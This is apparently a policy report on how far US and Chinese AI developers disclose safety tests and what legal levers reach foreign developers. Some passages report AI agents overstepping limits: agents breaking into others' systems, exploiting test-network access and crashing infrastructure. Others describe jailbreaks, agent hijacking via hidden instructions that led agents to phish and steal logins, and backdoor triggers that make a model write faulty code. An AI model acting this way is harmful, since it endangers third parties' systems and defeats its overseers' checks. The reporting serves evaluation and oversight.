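Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety, announced its 2026 report on 14 July in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. According to The Korea Times' account of the report, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the previous year. A developer needed results for just one release to be counted, so the figure doesn't show what share of releases came with results.

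SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted releases instead and got a much lower figure. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had such a result by launch. The researchers accepted many kinds of test, including tests for toxic language and privacy, but rejected general claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with claims too vague to count.

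The two counts are compatible, but both are misleading. Concordia's makes the companies look more open than they are, because one good report can offset a year of publishing nothing. SemiAnalysis's count is misleading because it goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results, and its 857 releases probably include many small or specialised models for which an American company would not write a system card either. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count cannot show how much more open they are. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which matters more for the reciprocity demand.

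Companies may have run such tests and kept the results private, and Chinese rules send much of the safety paperwork to regulators rather than the public. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that some blame limited testing on a shortage of computing power. A Chinese negotiator could therefore argue that American chip controls helped cause the limited testing Washington complains about. The shortage is a reasonable excuse for skipping long tests of AI agents, but not for withholding existing results.

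Chinese institutions publish some unflattering results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released its first full set of security results for coding models in November 2025. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026, with tests in June and July followed by certificates and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

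The standard of openness in the rest of the industry is also changing. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. An American request that Chinese companies match current practice would therefore require less disclosure than the same request a year or two earlier.

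### Grades for both countries' companies

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded five American companies, three Chinese ones and Mistral of France. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that they sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Four of the six areas bear most directly on disclosure and testing:

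| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
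| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, but two Chinese companies, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher overall than Elon Musk's xAI. They also beat Meta on current harms, a score based heavily on how models perform in safety tests. The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which all three failed. In that area, the experts looked for tests of dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests.

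Some of the gap may come from how the institute defines good practice. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the institute faulted them for "complete passivity" because they leave the most extreme risks to government guidance. But the Chinese state reviews services before release, and companies there are expected to follow its rules. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, though only one of the 2026 experts, Yi Zeng, works in China. Reviewers of the previous edition, in December 2025, did credit binding rules on labelling and incident reporting with giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

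Other indicators measure participation more than safety. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, which Z.ai did and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Another covers reporting to a process run by the G7, of which China is not a member. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful and often could not tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's F is therefore good evidence that the company publishes little, but much weaker evidence that it does little testing.

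Four leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

### Anthropic and Z.ai, item by item

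Anthropic and Z.ai received the highest grades in their countries and both answered the survey, so they are a fair pair for comparing disclosures more closely.

Anthropic publishes tests of whether its models can carry out AI research on their own and whether they scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute praised the effort Anthropic's testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, because a test that draws out less makes the model look safer than it is. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai has published no equivalent that covers cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

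Anthropic describes classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and has a written framework specifying which precautions apply at each level of danger. The institute still wanted Anthropic to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones. Z.ai has built some safety research into its products and has measures against threats from models used inside the company. But it has published no framework, so outsiders cannot tell what result would make it delay a release.

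The gap between the two companies is probably narrower on outside testing, at least in what they are obliged to do. Anthropic's framework commits it to third-party audits, though the institute judged OpenAI better than Anthropic on outside testing. The institute did not list outside testing among Z.ai's strengths.

Incidents are the hardest item to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a series of cases in which their agents broke into other people's systems, although no comprehensive federal rule requires them to disclose such cases. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the technical papers of Chinese laboratories describe milder events. Agents exploited network access that their test environments already allowed, and some crashed internal infrastructure. None of the papers describes an agent escaping a properly secured environment or causing an incident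 in another organisation's systems. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the absence of worse incidents from these papers is poor evidence that none occurred.

Z.ai's record also shows how official channels can reduce what the public sees. The company used to publish a ledger of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and it said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It has since removed the ledger and now says on its website that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. An American demand for more disclosure could therefore put a Chinese company in conflict with its own government.

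### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in 2026, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

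The gap in safeguards was much larger. When a common jailbreaking technique was used to get around the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. Hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment.

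CAISI also counted inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the American models. This is a political test, like China's test for "core socialist values", but the two favor opposing answers. No model could do well on both, so this part of the American evaluation could not serve as a common standard.

The centre's next major DeepSeek test, of V4 Pro in April 2026, measured capability rather than safety. CAISI (2026) ran the open-weight model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. It then compared V4 with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. A selection of the scores explains why the government and the company reached different conclusions:

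| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |

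To combine results like these, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use to mark exams of unequal difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model therefore succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results, gave each of the five fields equal weight, and set the scale so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 13. GPT-5.5 should thus solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

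CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In its own report, DeepSeek put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek could have reached that result without falsifying anything, because V4 does match Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, and a company that mostly reports the tests on which its model does well will make the model look more capable overall than it is. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek would have given the same account under a disclosure rule that let each developer pick its own tests, and American companies' published safety frameworks leave them much the same freedom.

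### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's latest model. They published preliminary results within about a week of its release on 16 July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

One test used 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, Kimi K3 32.2 per cent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 24.4 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and the Chinese models in none.

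The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, so the result applies best to small companies with weak security. Even one success in ten matters there, because an attacker can try again. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block either kind of work.

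Kimi K3 was less capable of an attack than the American models, which an advocate for Moonshot could cite as evidence that it is less dangerous. But an ordinary criminal might get more help from Kimi K3, because the public versions of the American models have outer safeguards that the evaluators switched off to measure the models' full ability.

### Are the American tests impartial?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which is a reason to doubt its impartiality. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The same NIST page describes the centre as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept it as a neutral auditor.

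DeepSeek's own papers reported a jailbreaking rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. CAISI used different tests and found a much larger difference, nearly twelvefold, but both sets of results showed DeepSeek's models to be easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" solved the problem. Yet China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, easily obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite a separate evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models.

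CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best model, but it later found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's claim about the trend is weaker. Its chart shows American models pulling further ahead, but the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, though it warned that this might not hold for the latest jump in American capabilities. Both institutes could be right, because UK AISI compared open models with all frontier models in one field, while CAISI compared two countries' models across five. A government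 that wanted to base a threshold for Chinese models on how many months they trail American ones would get a different answer depending on which measurement it used.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anyone can download V4 and repeat the public benchmarks, but nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, which the centre keeps private to stop developers from training on the answers. Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American comparison models in the Kimi K3 test were unnamed. Moonshot therefore cannot reproduce the comparison. UK AISI's involvement helps because a second government checked the work, but the UK is a close American ally.

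### Chinese tests of American models

No Chinese government body appears to have published a comparable evaluation of American models. The closest equivalent is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which announced the platform. These are mostly the dangers that American legislators worry about, so a Chinese organisation already applies something like a common standard to companies in both countries.

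Concordia AI's headline findings do not single out either country. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. DeepSeek's jailbreaking comparison was also a Chinese test of American models. Developers have an interest in how their competitors score, but this result embarrassed DeepSeek, which makes it more believable.

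### Who can test without permission

China's government could not easily test closed American models the way CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, because it would not have their weights. An evaluator with a model's weights can repeat a test on exactly the same version a year later, or retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see how much harm it could then do.

When someone tests a closed model through its owner's interface, the owner can record the questions, update the model mid-test or close the account. OpenAI terminated the China Media Project's accounts after the group tried just one of the prompts that had worked on DeepSeek. Closing accounts this way is a sensible precaution against criminals, but the company can't easily tell them from uninvited safety testers. Only the owner can switch off the outer safeguards, as happened for the Kimi K3 comparison, so testers need the owner's cooperation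 to measure a closed model's full ability.

Chinese developers tend to release their models' weights but publish little about how they tested them, while American developers tend to publish long test reports and keep the weights private. An equal disclosure requirement would mostly burden Chinese companies if it meant publishing system cards, and American companies if it meant letting outsiders test the model freely. There are exceptions in both countries. For example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, so a laboratory in Beijing can test it just as CAISI did.

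Open weights also make a company look worse in some comparisons. A closed developer can put filters around its model, while an evaluator who downloads an open model may see only how it behaves without filters. This is the right test of danger, because a criminal can download the unfiltered model too, but it is a rather harsh test of how careful the company is with its own product.

A developer that finds a serious problem in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave the two governments less than two weeks to test it first. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published them under a custom licence. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a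 Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of such models within 72 hours of release. That would warn users sooner, but it could prevent a dangerous release only if the developer agreed to wait for the result.

### What a test from outside cannot reach

Outside tests cannot settle one of Washington's main complaints, because a model's weights do not show how its developer trained it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report claiming that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An evaluator might notice that a Chinese model phrases things much like an American one, but the Chinese model could also have picked up that phrasing by training on American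 chatbots' answers that people had posted online. To settle the question, an investigator would need the training data or the company's records.

A foreign tester also cannot examine a model that the company has not released. OpenAI's Medicare incident happened during an internal exercise, and no test of the company's public products would have revealed it. Such tests would also have missed the agents that crashed Chinese companies' internal systems. Outsiders know about those crashes only because the developers wrote about them.

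Outside tests also cannot reveal a company's internal procedures. They can show that a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether the developer's staff knew this before the model was released. Even with survey answers from Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which of the company's internal bodies can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

Outside tests can miss harmful behavior even when testers can run a model freely. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer could train a model to write faulty code only when it sees a particular phrase. A five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10²⁰ possibilities, far too many for an evaluator to try. This is not evidence that any Chinese model has such a trigger, and an American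 developer could add one too. How confidently an inspector could rule out a trigger depends on what the company lets the inspector see.

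## Binding a foreign developer, and the laws that stand in the way

Suppose a Chinese developer with no American office publishes the weights of a powerful new model. American cloud companies host the model and sell access to it, and American businesses build it into their products. At the end of 2026, probably none of these companies would owe an American frontier-safety duty for the model. The developer would likely fall below the thresholds in the state laws, the cloud companies did not train the model, and their customers only use it. General laws on consumer protection and negligence would still apply to the American companies.

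Such arrangements are common. Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey use Chinese models, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed roughly 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

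### Laws on services offered at home

A government has the clearest authority over what companies offer inside its borders. The three American state laws can cover a foreign developer if people in those states use its model, but no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 appears to have crossed their threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese model used roughly 2 × 10^25.

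A cloud company that only runs the model is not a developer under these laws. It could become one by training the model further, because California counts the computation used for the original training and later modifications together. Starting from the largest Chinese model, it would have to add about 8 × 10^25 operations, four times what the Chinese developer used.

If a Chinese model crossed the threshold, a state attorney general could sue the developer but would struggle to make it pay. The state would normally have to deliver court papers through China's Ministry of Justice, and courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. A company with no American bank account or staff could ignore the judgment.

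Under China's Interim Measures, the CAC can have a foreign AI service blocked if it reaches users in mainland China and breaks Chinese rules. Blocking protects Chinese users from the service but doesn't make the foreign company test or disclose anything. The threat of blocking also gives Beijing little leverage, since China has approved no American model and American companies officially refuse Chinese users, as MacCarthy notes.

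### The European Union's local representative

The EU has a partial answer to the problem of regulating developers based abroad. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a company established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to Better Regulation's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents and met its other duties, and must keep the documents available to regulators for ten years. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the EU's AI Office why.

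Open-source models are exempt from the EU's requirement to appoint a representative unless they present systemic risk, according to the copy of the law in *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. A Chinese developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold for such risk, would therefore need a representative in Europe even if the model were open-source, but would have no duty in California. The developer of Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, would probably not need a representative in Europe or have a duty in California.

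The representative gives European officials someone to question and documents to inspect, but no hold over the developer's assets. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like California, though, it would have trouble collecting from a company with no assets in its territory. Its stronger power is to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, and European hosts would have to comply.

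No Chinese developer appears to have announced that it has appointed a representative. That is weak evidence of non-compliance, because nobody has to publish the representative's mandate, and the representative has to show it to the AI Office only on request. Developers can also sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document, to show how they will meet the Act's duties. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese company. Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it does.

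### Certificates for the American market

A government can also refuse to admit a model until it passes a test, as China does with its filing system. The US federal government has no equivalent, and Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created only a voluntary testing programme. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order expressly states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

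The administration then narrowed the programme. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told leading American companies that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American developers would volunteer their closed models for government tests while Chinese competitors faced none, which is close to the opposite of the reciprocity demand. American officials can still download and test the Chinese models' weights after publication, so they mainly gave up the chance to ask for a test beforehand.

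MacCarthy proposes a way to cover the hosted model. A neutral body would set standards covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test all models against them. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to make sure that a foreign open model was certified before hosting it. The duty would fall on companies that American courts can reach, and the Chinese developer would not need to cooperate, though the certificate would have the same limits as any test done from outside the developer.

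This is probably the most practical way to apply a safety standard to hosted weights, but users could get around it by downloading the model from a site in China and running it themselves. An American start-up could also retrain the model and offer it under a new name, so the law would have to define when a modified Chinese model stops being foreign.

Another worry is who would write the standard. OpenAI has called for mandatory government tests before release, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that this would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies form "a safety cartel",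 though he accepts that many of their safety concerns are genuine. Even if the tests are sound, a motive to exclude competitors is a good reason to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from choosing the pass mark.

### Procurement and supply-chain bans

Governments are large customers and can set terms for what they buy. The Pentagon and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, and some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it says support the Chinese military. China's finance ministry responded on 22 June by barring public bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, many of them in defence, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a paper from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls.

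These measures exclude companies because of their nationality or military ties. Alibaba could not get off the Pentagon's list by passing a safety audit, so the listing gives it no reason to commission one. Procurement could support the reciprocity demand if an agency offered to buy any model, Chinese or American, that met a published standard, but the offer would influence only companies that wanted government contracts. The developer in the hosted case sells nothing to the government, though a federal contractor might have to remove that developer's model.

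A supply-chain ban reaches private buyers too. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using technology from a "foreign adversary" if it poses an undue risk, and the department has used this power to ban Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. It drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to an Axios report relayed in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials also considered putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, or making American hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Of these measures, only the last would create a continuing duty, which would fall on the American host.

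A ban might also fail in court. The emergency-powers statute behind the 2019 order does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has established whether model weights count as informational materials. Officials may not need to resolve the question, because public warnings and the threat of sanctions can persuade cautious companies to drop Chinese models without a ban. But a company that drops a model for fear of future rules does not learn whether it was safe, and the model's developer still has no standard to meet.

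### Chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers want advanced American chips, so chip controls give the US government leverage over companies that have no office in the United States. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to cover remote use of the chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

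Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge. If a foreign data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also binds the data centre's operator, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to

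12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If those chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would carry out about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They could repeat Kimi K2's training in roughly four months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The chip rule therefore affects Chinese developers far below the amount of training compute at which American safety laws begin to apply.

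BIS could use this leverage to impose a safety standard, for example by granting a licence only if the Chinese customer accepted an independent audit. It has attached conditions to chip exports before. According to National Law Review, in January 2026 it allowed case-by-case exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, subject to nine certifications, one of which barred cloud companies from transferring model weights trained on the chips. An audit condition would be new, and Chinese officials who already see talk of AI safety as a way to contain China could cite it as an example.

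Such a condition works only on a company that expects to get the chips under a licence. It has no hold on a developer that uses Chinese chips or obtains American ones illegally, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing in July. BIS may also lack the authority to regulate remote use of chips. It had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that authority, but the bill has not become law. The rule also doesn't cover the hosted model once its weights are public, because a data centre in Virginia that runs the model for American customers exports no chips.

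### Getting Beijing to make the rule

The remaining option is to persuade the Chinese government, which has direct authority over the developer, to legislate. Washington could offer lower tariffs or more chips in exchange. A Chinese law would bind every developer in the country, including those with no foreign business, but Beijing would decide what the law required and how strictly to enforce it.

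China has already voluntarily borrowed the compute threshold from the American standard. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The controls would cover the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on a public ranking. ChinaTalk reported that one of the ministries told companies it had referred to international practice. The parameter test suits Chinese models better than the compute test, since many of them have a huge number of parameters but use few at a time. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the parameter test.

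China's draft export controls would require a licence to export the weights, source code or intermediate versions of a controlled model. The draft exempts weights that are already public, so it would not affect copies of Kimi K3 on American servers. It also leaves out access through apps and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Companies had until 15 November to comment, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately.

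The draft is meant to protect intellectual property and state security, and it does not require a safety audit. But if its final form treats free publication as an export, Chinese officials will have to approve the most powerful open models before foreigners can download them. They could then ask for tests of dangerous capabilities as part of the application. American negotiators who want equal results might get further by asking China to include those tests than by trying to make Moonshot comply with California law.

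### Chinese laws on giving information to foreigners

Chinese law might prevent a Chinese company from cooperating with an American auditor, even if it wanted to. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids companies and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of Chinese authorities. If the consequences are serious, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence to operate.

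It isn't clear how far this would stop a safety audit. A private auditor hired by the company is not a law-enforcement body, but the Illinois law would require the company to send the auditor's redacted report to the state attorney general, who is a law-enforcement official. The federal centre that tests AI models is neither a court nor a police force, though it belongs to the same department as the bureau that enforces export controls. A careful lawyer in Hangzhou would probably tell the company to ask for approval in all these cases.

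Two other laws create risks for people involved in an audit. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence, and officials decide doubtful cases. A developer that works with the Chinese military or police may not know which training records it can show auditors. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers supplying foreigners with documents and data relating to "national security and interests", even if they are unclassified. Auditors have reason to take this seriously. In March 2023, before the revision took effect, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese employees.

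China also has rules to counter foreign laws. Its 2021 Blocking Rules let the commerce ministry forbid people in China to comply with a foreign measure. Another law from that year lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out foreign sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. In April 2026 the State Council added regulations against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". These cover foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). The South China Morning Post reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the regulations' "broad scope, vague language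 and wide discretion".

Chinese officials soon used the regulations against a foreign regulator's inquiries. The EU was investigating the Chinese retailer JD.com under its foreign subsidy rules and had sought information from organisations in China. On 19 August the Ministry of Justice declared these cross-border inquiries improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. An American regulator that asked Moonshot for training logs would be making a similar inquiry.

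These laws give Beijing a veto over each foreign audit, though Chinese officials can let one proceed by approving the transfer of data or declining to object. Beijing lifted such a veto on the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York after the two governments agreed on terms. An American law that ordered Chinese companies to open their files without Beijing's agreement would force them to break either that law or China's, and most have far more to lose in China.

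### American export controls and foreign inspectors

A reciprocal arrangement would also bring Chinese inspectors to OpenAI and Anthropic, which American law makes difficult. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even in a San Francisco office, counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). An American company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese auditor can read certain technical documents. Stricter rules apply to military technical data and to nuclear weapons secrets, which may come up when testing whether a model can help someone build such a weapon. Published information, such as a system card or the weights of gpt-oss, is generally exempt.

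The export rules used to be clearer about which parts of a model they covered. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Between those dates, it showed that it could control models without a published rule.

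On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which in the company's view exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

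A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back online by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

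The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The letter also relied on a new legal theory, treating each foreigner's access to the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

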